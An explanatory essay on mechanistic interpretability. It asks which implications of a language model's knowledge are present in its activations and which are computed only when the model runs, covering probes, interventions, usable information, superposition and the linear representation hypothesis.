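# Which parts of a language model's knowledge can be read from its activations, and which are computed only when it runs

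## The claim and the parts of a language model it refers to

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Engineers write the procedure that trains it, but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this fact in its survey of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the numbers inside a network to find out how it produces its behaviour. These numbers are either *weights*, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every text, or *activations*, which the network computes afresh for each text. Researchers often look at a model's activations to find out what it has learned, but they disagree about how much they can find there.

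In 2024, a commenter on the forum LessWrong took a middle position in that dispute. The comment appeared under *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability*, a post whose author considered the study of weights and activations "pretty doomed". The commenter expected language models to "encode many salient learned aspects of their environments", and expected researchers to be able to detect most of these at specific places in the activations. But they did not expect a model to encode all the implications of what it had learned, and they doubted that anyone could work out all of those implications without running the model. They added that language models are not special in this respect.

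### The king, the farmer and the bandit

The post compares a trained network to a king. Its author thought it perverse to study the arrangement of a king's molecules, because contact between farmers and bandits is what explains him. Any information the molecules carry about his place in society is spread so thinly that missing a small fraction of them would lose it. The author thought a trained network was similar. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights little by little to improve the predictions, leaves imprints of the world's large structures on the network, but these imprints "have no reason to be concentrated in any one spot". The author thought it more relevant to study how outside things such as the training data shape a model, while admitting that the data are a jumble. The author also conceded that future architectures might concentrate their representations more, and that interpretability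 might then work better.

An essay by the same author gives a statistical version of this outlook. tailcalled, in *[LDSL#2] Latent variable models, network models, and linear diffusion of sparse lognormals*, describes extreme outcomes as the product of causes that multiply one another. The effects then spread outward and mostly add up. An epidemic grows through contact between infected and uninfected people. It also keeps people away from work, but the missed work does not spread the epidemic. On this view, a book about kings is a late and faint effect of kings, and even a large number of such books need not contain what produced them.

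One reply accepted the argument for weights but rejected it for activations. A king's role matters in some situations, as when farmers meet bandits, and hardly at all in others, as when the tide comes in. A model that can tell these situations apart will predict text better. Many further inferences can use this distinction once the model computes it, so training should favour one shared *feature* (a property of the input or the world that activations may carry) over redundant and incomplete copies. The claim quoted above divides roughly into two cases. This argument is a good reason to expect a shared feature where many predictions depend on the same thing, but a much weaker reason to expect one for a consequence that only one rare question would require.

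The post's author answered that "king" covers four different things a model might represent:

- **The root cause of kings**, meaning the conflict between farmers and bandits. The author allowed that models may represent such conflicts as material events, but probably as disconnected ones, without enough depth to derive what follows from them.
- **The whole of kings**, including a king's effect on the kingdom. Here the verdict was a flat no. The whole had broken into scattered pieces before training began, and the models received only some of the pieces.
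- **The material form of a king**, down to the molecules. The author found this doubtful. Models can describe how physical things behave, so they must have some knowledge of the matter, but the descriptions run over many words and may not correspond to any one representation.
- **The symbols for kings**, such as the word "king". Models would no doubt represent these, and researchers might even find an axis that tracks talk about farmers and bandits.

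The author thought that most people have no representation of the whole of kings, but that they could develop one by learning to see everything important as flowing from the sun. The reply was a thought experiment in which a hundred members of the forum's community each name something important to them and say how it came to be, then answer the same question about each successive answer, 25 times. At least half would mention at some point that the sun shines. With guidance, all of them could trace their answers back to the sun, but nobody thinks about the sun when deciding on a tofu stir-fry for dinner. The remark about salient features and their implications restated this point.

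The author replied that the sun's importance is an "implication" only for someone who pictures the world from one moment to the next. If the picture instead branches out from the sun, that importance is already part of its structure. So whether a system holds a piece of knowledge or has to derive it depends on how the system organises what it knows, and this could differ between two systems that give the same answers. Asked for an example of the kind of world model they preferred, the author described one that tracks the flow of resources, as in company accounts where revenue from each product adds up to a total and then splits into profits and expenses. The commenter then asked whether language models were supposed to lack concentrated representations of such flows and, if not, what they did lack. The author didn't answer directly, but granted that a suitable prompt might make a network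 represent things in the preferred format, at least in fragments. But people don't normally use models that way, so the result would be little help in understanding how the network works. By then the two sides disagreed mostly about whether the contents of activations matter, rather than about what those contents are.

The same thing happened with the main evidence that commenters brought against the post. A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic had used it to find many abstract features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, which seems to contradict the post's prediction. The author replied that these are features of words and text, not of reality. That reply makes the position hard to test, because it would fit any feature that anyone found. Doubts about the tool continued after the thread.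 *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, but that a month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that was optimistic about an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

### Four claims

The commenter's remark contains four claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

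- **(A)** Salient learned features are detectable at specific places in activation space.
- **(B)** Models do not encode all the implications of those features anywhere.
- **(C)** Nobody can in general determine the implications without running the model.
- **(D)** None of this is peculiar to language models.

Read literally, B is hard to deny, because even a few facts have unlimited consequences and a model computes a finite set of numbers. The interesting question is which implications a model encodes, and how many steps they are from the learned facts. C does not follow from B, because an outsider who knew what the model had learned and which inferences it tends to draw might still predict an implication that is absent from the activations. The commenter was also least firm about C, writing only that they did not "particularly expect" such a method to exist. D compares models with people,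 so measurements on models alone cannot settle it.

### One prompt on its way through a model

Almost all current language models are *transformers*. The short prompt *The farmers paid the king to keep away the* is enough to show their parts. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a model works with. This prompt would have nine tokens, one for each word. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In a model with about seven billion weights, such a vector might have 4,096 entries. At this stage, the vector for *king* contains no information about farmers or payment.

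The nine vectors now go through a stack of *layers*, perhaps 32 in a model of that size. Each token position keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. If *x* is the vector at one position before a layer, the vector after the layer is

*x* + *a* + *m*

where *a* comes from attention and *m* from a feed-forward network, a block that works on each position separately.

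*Attention* is the step that moves information between positions. An attention unit at the final *the* gives a score to each position up to and including its own and converts the scores into positive shares that sum to one. It then computes a vector from each of those positions and adds the vectors together, weighted by their shares. Large shares for *farmers* and *king* would bring information about who is paying whom to the final *the*, where the model must predict a noun. Attention in these models never uses later positions, so the activations at *king* cannot depend on any word after it. If experimenters find a fact in those activations, it cannot have come from a question later in the text.

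After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Bandits* and *wolves* might both get high probabilities. The run from the input tokens to these probabilities is one *forward pass*. In this example, the layers produce 9 × 4,096 × 32 residual-stream values, or about 1.2 million, and the model's seven billion weights do not change.

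To write more than one token, the model adds each new token to the text and runs again. *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability* describes this loop as a connection from outputs back to inputs that interpretability research rarely models. The loop also makes possible a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Suppose someone asks how a failed harvest would affect the king. A model might write that the farmers will have little to sell, then that they cannot pay him, and then that he will run short of money. Each sentence becomes input to the forward passes that follow. Without the written steps, the model would have to work out the harvest's effect on the king's finances in a single pass.

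The harvest example shows where the four claims apply. A salient feature of the prompt is that somebody is paying for protection, and according to A, researchers can find this feature at some position and layer. It also follows, given some ordinary knowledge, that a bad harvest would leave the king poorer. But nothing in the nine tokens raises that subject, and according to B, it may be nowhere in those 1.2 million numbers. Activations exist only while a model runs, so even A requires a run of some kind. C is the claim that there is no general shortcut for learning the model's answer about the harvest without running the model on a text that raises the matter. As an example of D, a person who read the sentence about the farmers probably did not think of the harvest either.

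### Reading activations and changing them

In claim A, a "specific place" means a token position, a layer and a *direction*, which is a fixed vector in activation space. One commenter on the post agreed that concepts have no "one spot" if that means a particular entry in the network's list of weights, but a different description of the same numbers might still separate the concepts cleanly. Barez and colleagues trace the idea that networks spread a concept over many units to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains how a concept can be spread out and still have a place. A concept usually involves many activations, and a single neuron may take part in several unrelated computations, yet in many experiments the information about a concept behaves approximately like a direction.

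Researchers look for one by training a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that predicts a feature from activations. For the prompt above, they might collect several thousand sentences, half of them about paying for protection, and run each through the model. They would save the residual-stream vector *x* at, for example, the last token after layer 15. A *linear probe* then fits a vector *w* and a number *b* so that the weighted sum *w* · *x* + *b* is positive for the protection sentences and negative for the rest. Researchers test the probe on sentences that were not used to fit it. Barez and colleagues recount that such probes were popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to ask whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. They also warn that finding information in activations takes care to interpret. For claim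 B, the difficulty is interpreting a probe's failure. The fact may be encoded at another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up, so it is much harder to show that a fact is not encoded anywhere than to show that it is encoded at a particular layer.

An *intervention* changes an activation during a run to see whether the output changes as the supposed feature predicts. Researchers could run a second prompt in which the farmers pay a *shepherd*, copy the activations at that word into the first run at *king*, and check whether *wolves* becomes more likely relative to *bandits*. They can also strengthen or remove a single feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known case. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and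 in pictures, and that reached its strongest activations only when the bridge was present. They then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model ordinarily answered that it had none, but with this change it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the feature is a cause of the model's behaviour and not just a correlate of the bridge.

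An intervention could also have settled one of the arguments under *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability*. A commenter mentioned a gender feature in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, whose removal changed the probabilities of pronouns. The question was whether removing it would also impair the model's ability to talk about anisogamy, the difference in size between egg and sperm cells. The commenter did not expect such a small model to have a feature that covered both, but noted that the much larger GPT-4o explained the connection fluently when asked. The post's author agreed that GPT-4o must have some information about it, but thought it unlikely to be in the weights or the activations. That cannot be literally true, because a forward pass uses only the input, the weights and the activations. Elsewhere in the thread, the author made the more defensible claim that many independent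 traces of the real thing each affect the output, without a single simple representation underlying them. If so, removing the feature that affects pronouns should leave the model's ability to explain anisogamy largely intact, whereas removing a shared feature would impair both. Nobody in the exchange reported trying this on a large model.

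## What it means to represent a fact or only to imply it

When a model answers a question correctly, its activations may have contained the answer before the question came, or the model may have worked it out in response. The output is the same in both cases. Claim B, that models do not encode all the implications of what they have learned, depends on telling the two cases apart. Philosophers and logicians drew most of the necessary distinctions decades before language models existed.

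### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's early-1980s essay *Styles of Mental Representation* describes three ways a system can represent something. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains them using facts about a donkey. An *explicit* representation is a physical object inside the system that has a meaning under some scheme of interpretation and that the system can interpret and use. A database that contains the sentences "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" represents both facts explicitly. It also *implicitly* represents whatever those sentences logically imply, such as the fact that Eeyore has ears, even if nobody has ever considered it.

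Implicit representation in this sense depends only on logic. The database implies that Eeyore has ears even if it comes without a program that can draw inferences. Dennett therefore distinguished implicit facts from *potentially explicit* ones, which a system could actually derive. A machine that proves theorems from Euclid's axioms implicitly represents every theorem of Euclidean geometry, but it will only ever derive some of them. The forum claim involves both notions. The facts that a model supposedly fails to encode are implicit in it, but running the model can reveal at most the potentially explicit ones.

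Dennett's example of the third kind, *tacit* representation, is a pocket calculator. It gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up a rule that 2 + 2 = 4, because engineers designed its circuits to conform to arithmetic. If it worked from a table of sums, the entries would be explicit representations. Spitzer generalises that a tacit representation is whatever gives a system a certain disposition without the system consulting it. Spitzer also argues that such circuitry deserves to be called a representation, since it carries information about how to add and has the function of doing so. This is a low bar because, as Spitzer admits, "information" has only its everyday meaning here.

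*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* applies Dennett's idea to neural networks. A chess player would be expected to represent the board explicitly, but must still choose a move. If that choice required another representation, the regress would never end, so at some point there must be mechanisms that simply produce the right result. A network could therefore play legal knight moves without any feature that stands for the rule about knights. The starkest example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it picks one move over another after searching 200 moves ahead. Something in the program must register the choice, but the reasons for it may not be represented in any part smaller than the whole system. The example is meant only to show that tacit computation can exist, and its author would be surprised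 to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model.

Researchers commonly argue that many features must remain undiscovered, since models can state facts for which nobody has found a feature. The same author points out that this follows only if a model must explicitly represent everything it can state, which may not be true.

### When a rule is really in the system

Talk of tacit knowledge can become too cheap. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might behave as if it followed a rule about pointed and floppy ears, and equally as if it followed a rule about slitted and round pupils. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses this example to separate mere conformity to a rule from tacit knowledge of it, and takes the conditions for tacit knowledge from a 1990 paper by the philosopher Martin Davies. There are three:

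- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- *Causal systematicity*: where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism must be responsible for all of them. Davies asks for "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor".
- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs that belong together must share some property that brings this mechanism into play.

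The second condition matters most. Imagine two networks that both complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" with *Paris*. One has memorised each sentence separately, and the other has a single mechanism for the Eiffel Tower's location. Their outputs on these sentences are the same, but we can tell the networks apart by intervening, for the same reason as with pronouns and anisogamy, which is that only a change to a shared mechanism alters every answer about the tower.

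Davies thought neural networks with distributed representations would fail the third condition. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs somewhat from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs may share no property that could trigger the same mechanism. Budding replies that language models map inputs with similar meanings to nearby vectors, and that nearness is enough. Nearness alone seems insufficient, since sentences about the Brandenburg Gate also lie close to sentences about the Eiffel Tower, and the model must distinguish them. The experiments Budding cites are better support, though Budding calls the evidence preliminary. In 2022, Meng and colleagues changed a fact in a language model and found that the new answer carried over to paraphrases of the original prompt.

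Paraphrases test whether one mechanism serves a fact across many wordings, but not whether the fact's consequences change with it. In Budding's illustration, a consequence also changes. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model describes a walk to the tower that passes the Brandenburg Gate. Even so, the common factor may be in the weights. A model can have tacit knowledge of the tower's location while it processes a soup recipe, even though its activations need not carry that location then. So a finding of tacit knowledge does not settle claims A and B, which are about activations.

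### Logical omniscience

The standard logic of belief, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka in the 1960s, does not distinguish between believing something and having beliefs that imply it. In this logic, a person believes a sentence if it is true in every possible world compatible with what they believe. If *p* is true in all of those worlds and *p* implies *q*, then *q* is true in all of them too, so the person believes *q*. They therefore believe every logical truth and every consequence of their beliefs, however remote. For example, anyone who accepted the axioms of geometry would already believe all its theorems. Logicians call this defect *logical omniscience*.

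Hector Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) avoids it by using two kinds of belief. Implicit belief works as before and covers all the logical consequences of what a person believes. For explicit belief, Levesque replaced possible worlds with *situations*, which may support the truth of a sentence, its falsity, both or neither. A person explicitly believes a sentence if every situation in a certain set supports its truth.

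This can block an inference. Suppose someone explicitly believes *D*, "Eeyore is a donkey", and also "not *D*, or *E*", where *E* is "Eeyore has ears". Their set of situations may include one that supports both the truth and the falsity of *D* and leaves *E* open. That situation supports both beliefs, the second because it supports "not *D*", but it does not support *E*. The person therefore explicitly believes both premises but not the conclusion. They still believe *E* implicitly, because no possible world makes *D* both true and false.

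Levesque's logic uses a situation in which a donkey is not a donkey to describe somebody who has merely failed to draw a conclusion, which is odd. Explicit belief also remains closed under some inferences. Anyone who explicitly believes *D* also explicitly believes "*D*, or the moon is made of cheese", yet nobody would expect to find this sentence stored in a brain or a network. So the logic shows that one can consistently separate explicit and implicit belief, but an experimenter who wants to know what to look for also needs an account of where a fact is and how much work it takes to get it out.

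### Presence and access

In *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), David Kirsh describes computation as making implicit information explicit, as when someone works out that the cube root of 125 is 5. On his account, information is more explicit the less computation a particular system needs before it can use it. The fifth root of 3125 is hard for most people to work out, but someone who has memorised the powers of 5 only has to recall it.

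*Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) contrasts this *procedural* view with the classical view of Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, for whom a fact is explicit if a distinct physical symbol encodes it by its form. The classical view models representations on written words, which have a definite location, keep their meaning when moved and are immediately available to a reader. Kirsh thought it risky to expect the same of mental representations and gave priority to availability, though on Steiner's reading he still required some distinct physical presence. Other procedural theorists, such as Andy Clark, dropped that requirement.

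Steiner criticises both views. Brains do not seem to contain neat symbols of Fodor's kind, and the connection strengths in a neural network can influence what it does without any symbol for their content appearing. On the procedural view, information in a specialised system, such as early vision, is not explicitly represented if the rest of the mind cannot access it. The view also fails to distinguish information that is accessible at a given moment from information that is being accessed at that moment. Steiner defines a system as explicitly representing something at a given time if, at that time, it contains a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content. Two such structures may share some parts, but not all.

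Steiner was writing about human minds, but the point about timing fits transformers unusually well. The weights make the capital of France accessible on every run, but the activations carry it only on some runs, and B is about those runs. Steiner's allowance for shared parts also suits activations, because many features can involve the same neurons. The definition lacks a test, and its phrase "has the function of carrying" doesn't specify how hard the content may be to extract.

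### Why "encoded anywhere" needs a limit

Whether a model encodes an implication "anywhere" is a trivial question unless we limit how the implication can be extracted. For example, a decoder could take the nine tokens of the prompt about the farmers who pay the king, append a question about a failed harvest, and run a complete copy of the model on the result. It would recover exactly the answer the model would give. By this standard, the tokens encode that answer before the first layer runs, and B is false of every model.

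Ordinary information theory does not distinguish between representing a fact and only implying it. Once the weights and the question are fixed, the text determines the probabilities that the model assigns to every answer, so it already contains all the information about them. The network's layers can only preserve this information or lose some of it, which is partly why probes can succeed on networks with random weights. But the layers do put information into a form that later layers can use.

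Yilun Xu and colleagues supplied a measure of this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Choose a class *V* of permitted decoders. A decoder *f* sees a value *x*, such as an activation vector, and assigns a probability *f*[*x*](*y*) to each possible value *y* of the feature in question. It also assigns probabilities *f*[∅](*y*) when it sees nothing. Two quantities describe how well the best decoder in the class does, with lower values for better predictions:

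*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) that any *f* in *V* can approach

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[∅](*y*) that any *f* in *V* can approach

The usable information is the improvement that comes from seeing *x*:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

The class *V* must include decoders that ignore *x*, so that access to *x* never makes the best prediction worse. The measure reduces to mutual information if *V* contains every possible function, and to what a linear probe could extract if *V* contains only linear probes.

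Suppose a text places Ann in either Paris or Berlin, and Ben likewise, with all four combinations equally common. A residual-stream vector carries Ann's city as a number *a*, which is +1 for Paris and −1 for Berlin, and Ben's as a number *b* in the same way. Someone who can't see the vector can only guess whether Ann and Ben are in the same city, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. A linear probe does no better, because any weighted sum of *a* and *b* has the same average when the cities match as when they differ. The vector therefore gives the probe zero usable information about whether they match. A decoder that can multiply gets the full bit, since *ab* is +1 exactly when the cities match. If a later layer computes *ab* and adds it to the residual stream as a further number, a linear probe can also extract the full bit, even though *a* and *b* already determined *ab*.

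So computation can create usable information, even though it can never create ordinary information. An encrypted message is an extreme example, because it may completely determine the original text and still be useless to any decoder that cannot break the cipher.

The definition leaves the choice of *V* to the experimenter, and a different choice can reverse the conclusion. Linear decoders are a reasonable default for transformers because attention and feed-forward blocks both begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so a linear probe can read roughly what the next layer can use directly. B can then be answered by checking whether, for a given implication, the usable information is clearly above zero at any position and layer before the text requires it.

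### Counting the implications

Simple arithmetic already makes it unlikely that the answer is yes for every implication. Imagine a model that has learned about 1,000 entities and 20 relations, such as *employer* or *closest rival*, and suppose that every relation leads from each entity to exactly one other. Then there are

- 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 one-step facts,
- 1,000 × 20 × 20 = 400,000 two-step chains, such as the closest rival of Ann's employer, and
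- 1,000 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 8 million three-step chains.

Each further step multiplies the number of chains by 20. At six steps there are 64 billion, about nine times the number of weights in a seven-billion-weight model. These chains add no information to the 20,000 facts. Identifying one entity among 1,000 takes about ten bits, so storing the facts takes roughly 200,000 bits, but a separate table of the three-step answers alone would take about 80 million.

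The limit on activations is even tighter. Each name in a text is the start of 8,000 three-step chains, and a list of their endpoints would take up about 80,000 bits. A residual-stream vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits, so it could not hold the whole list even if it held nothing else.

This shows that storing every chain separately would take a lot of capacity, but a model may still store some of them. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris and Paris is in France, so "the Eiffel Tower is in France" is a two-step chain, but countless texts state it outright and a model can learn it as a single fact. If just one in a hundred three-step chains were that familiar, there would be 80,000 familiar ones, four times the number of one-step facts. The counting argument therefore applies mostly to rare combinations. It also depends on the chains having nothing in common. If thousands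 of them end in Europe, for instance, one shared feature could cover them all.

### Five cases

For any fact that follows from what a model has learned or been told, there are five possibilities:

1. A linear probe can read the fact from the activations before the text asks for it, and interventions confirm that the model uses it.
2. The activations contain the information at that stage, but a decoder has to do further computation to extract it, as with Ann and Ben's cities before any layer has compared them.
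3. The fact is missing until a question calls for it, and the model then produces it in the later layers of the same forward pass.
4. The model produces the fact only if it can write out intermediate steps.
5. The model does not produce the fact at all.

A powerful enough decoder would move everything from case 3 into case 2, so the boundary between them needs a rule. A workable one is to ask whether the decoder needs knowledge that the activations don't supply. If the activations represent Ann's city and Ben's city, the decoder can tell whether they are the same by comparing them. To name the mayor of Ann's city, however, it also needs to know who the mayor is, and that fact may exist only in the weights until someone asks the model about it. A probe could learn the mayors from its training examples, so a fair test uses cities that those examples left out.

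A fact that a probe can read but the model never uses does not belong on the list, because it does not affect the model's answers.

Philosophers often ask whether a person who has never considered the matter knows that zebras don't wear overcoats. Most people would answer at once, though presumably no such sentence was stored in their heads. The fact may not even be implicit in Dennett's sense, unless they already held some generalisation such as that wild animals wear no clothes. It seems to belong in case 3. The example is harder to classify for a language model. A linear probe trained on the names of many people and animals to predict who wears coats would very probably get zebras right, but it might do so merely by detecting that a zebra is an animal. The activations would then represent only that premise, and the model would still have to compute the conclusion about overcoats. Testing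 the probe on Paddington Bear, an animal who wears a duffel coat, and on a few similar exceptions would show which property it had detected.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers considers what an interpreter should look for. He proposes *thought logging*, which would record all of an AI system's relevant propositional attitudes over time. A *propositional attitude* is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing that the harvest failed or wanting it to succeed. The log must be limited to relevant attitudes because a list of everything the system would agree to when asked would never end. It would include the facts that zebras don't wear overcoats, that they don't wear raincoats, that they don't wear bowler hats, and so on.

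A log of what is active at each moment would be finite. It would contain facts in case 1, and facts in case 3 once the model produces them. But it could miss what matters most. A goal that stays idle until the right circumstances arise would not appear in the log before then, and some goals might never appear. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that many animals effectively pursue reproductive success through many separate behaviours, without representing that goal internally.

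The product of two twenty-digit numbers follows from the numbers and the rules of arithmetic. It belongs in case 4 for a model that gets it right only by writing out the working, because a forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps. If someone multiplies two secret primes of five thousand digits each and gives a model the result, the primes follow from it just as strictly. But they belong in case 5, because no publicly known method would let a model recover them on today's computers, however much it wrote. A model that had seen the primes in training might still recall them, much as Kirsh's reader of roots recalls the powers of 5. Which case a fact belongs in therefore depends on the model and the text.

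## Features as directions, and which features get one

According to claim A, researchers can find a model's salient features at specific places in activation space. Most research on this looks for directions, and the *linear representation hypothesis* is the general statement that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counts five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. It also finds that these papers mean different things by the phrase.

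### The hypothesis in symbols

Let *x* be the residual-stream vector at one token position and layer, with *d* entries. According to the hypothesis, *x* is approximately a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

*x* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ

Each *a*ᵢ is the direction for one feature, which is the same for every text, and *z*ᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current text. The sum is *sparse*, meaning that only a small number *k* of the *m* strengths are nonzero. In the prompt about the farmers who pay the king, features for payment and royalty would have large strengths, and features for football or Spanish would be at zero.

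This equation describes how features enter the activations. As Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, people usually also assume that a linear probe can read the features back. For that, each feature needs a vector *b*ᵢ such that the weighted sum *b*ᵢ · *x* is close to *z*ᵢ, and *b*ᵢ can differ from *a*ᵢ. Suppose the direction for cats is (1, 0) and the direction for happiness is (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat strength 2 and happiness strength 1 then has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Projecting it on the cat direction gives 2.6, which is too high because the two directions overlap. The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives exactly 2 because it is at right angles to the happiness direction. So the best vector for reading a feature may not be the best one to add to strengthen it.

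Lee and colleagues distinguish several versions of the hypothesis. The *weak* version is that networks represent some features as directions, and the *strong* version is that they represent all their features this way. A *causal* version, from Park and colleagues, covers concepts defined by opposed pairs, such as *king* and *queen* or *man* and *woman*. It requires that the differences within the pairs point in the same direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that these requirements can be unified under a suitable way of measuring angles, but their proof covers only the last layer. The causal version is also hard to apply to a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite.

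A single counterexample would refute the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". Evidence that one feature is a direction doesn't show that another feature is, or that the same feature is a direction in the model's successor. Studies that use the same name for a feature may also refer to different things. One study of gender turned masculine nouns into feminine ones, while another examined gender bias in sentences such as one about asking a nurse a question.

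Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linearity is testable only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. Once researchers fix these and choose a tolerable error, they can check whether any linear probe stays within it. Whether the model uses what the probe reads is a separate question that requires an intervention to test. The choices greatly affect the results. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes did poorly at telling black pieces from white ones but reached 99% at telling "mine" from "yours". Claim A thus covers many separate hypotheses, and any general verdict on it must extrapolate from the features tested so far.

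### More features than dimensions

A vector with 4,096 entries has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. *Superposition* is the idea that networks fit in the extra features by using directions that are not all at right angles. This can work because most features are absent from most texts.

A small example has three features in only two dimensions. Their directions are (1, 0) for payment, (−0.5, 0.87) for royalty and (−0.5, −0.87) for Spanish, each 120° from the other two. Each feature has strength 1 when present, and its probe projects the activation onto that feature's direction.

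| Features present | Activation | Payment reading | Royalty reading | Spanish reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Payment and royalty | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are distorted, but a cut-off at 0.25 still correctly identifies which features are present when there are one or two. When all three are present, their directions cancel out, and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them.

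Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions a model needs to hold *m* features in superposition if linear probes must be able to read every one. Each of the *k* active features can disturb the reading of another feature by the amount the two overlap. In the worst case these errors all add up, so keeping the total below ε requires every overlap to be smaller than about ε/*k*. Random directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, so *d* has to grow with the square of *k*. It only has to grow with the logarithm of *m*, because large overlaps between random directions are exponentially rare. About *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough, and any arrangement needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) · log(*m*/*k*). Nonlinear decoders need far fewer, about *k* log(*m*/*k*), according to older results from compressed sensing.

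If ten features are active at once and every reading must be accurate to within 0.5, the construction in their proof needs roughly 23,000 dimensions for a million features and 34,000 for a billion. But doubling the number of active features to twenty raises the requirement for a million features to about 91,000 dimensions.

These figures guarantee success even for the worst combination of features. Ordinary combinations are easier because the disturbances mostly cancel. With random directions and active features of strength 1, the total disturbance is typically about √(*k*/*d*). In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, 30 active features would disturb a reading by about 0.09, and an absent feature would almost never pass a cut-off of 0.5. With 100 active features, the disturbance would be about 0.16, and around 700 absent features out of a million would pass the cut-off.

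For claim B, the number of features active at once therefore matters much more than the total number a model has. In the counting example from the previous section, each name started 8,000 three-step chains. If every name switched on a separate feature for the end of each chain, the typical disturbance would be about 1.4, which is more than the strength of the features themselves, so the model doesn't have the capacity to activate all of them together. But it could have separate directions for millions of such conclusions if only a few dozen were active in any one text. Capacity alone therefore doesn't rule out storing many implications, but the model would still need weights that switch on the right ones. Garg and colleagues also note that the next layer computes only one weighted sum of the activations per neuron, so it cannot pick out every available feature individually.

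### Directions, circles and spirals

Researchers can look for a direction by training a probe on labelled examples. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists many successes, including the sentiment of film reviews and the political perspective of a text. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions for the latitude and longitude of places and for the release dates of books in Llama 2 and Pythia models. Coordinates show how a few features can support many implications. A set of 1,000 cities has about half a million pairs, and the latitudes determine which city in each pair is further north, so a model with a latitude direction would need to store 1,000 numbers instead of a comparison for every pair.

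Without labels, researchers can find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that takes an activation *x*, computes a long list of strengths *z*ᵢ, and rebuilds *x* by adding up the vectors *z*ᵢ*a*ᵢ. Training adjusts the directions *a*ᵢ so that the rebuilt activations come close to the originals while most strengths are zero. This method assumes the equation of the linear representation hypothesis and fits it to the data. It would return a list of directions for almost any activations, so the list itself is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Changing a feature and observing the effect gives better evidence, as when researchers changed the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and the model described itself differently. The length of the list also doesn't show how many features the model has. If a model combines three directions for languages with three for topics, a large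 autoencoder may list nine features, one for each pair, such as "Spanish text about football".

Much of the evidence against the strong version comes from things that repeat in a cycle. Lee and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and do the same with the months of the year. A circle takes two dimensions. If Monday is at angle zero and each day adds a seventh of a turn, a day's coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle. Neither coordinate is a feature anyone would name, and the cosine is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. But together they put Sunday next to Monday, which a single scale from one to seven cannot do.

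Numbers have a related shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three language models represent the numbers in two-digit additions as a spiral. A spiral can combine a straight axis for a number's size with a circle for a property that repeats, such as its last digit. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, also describes smooth curves for years in history and for the position of characters in a line of text.

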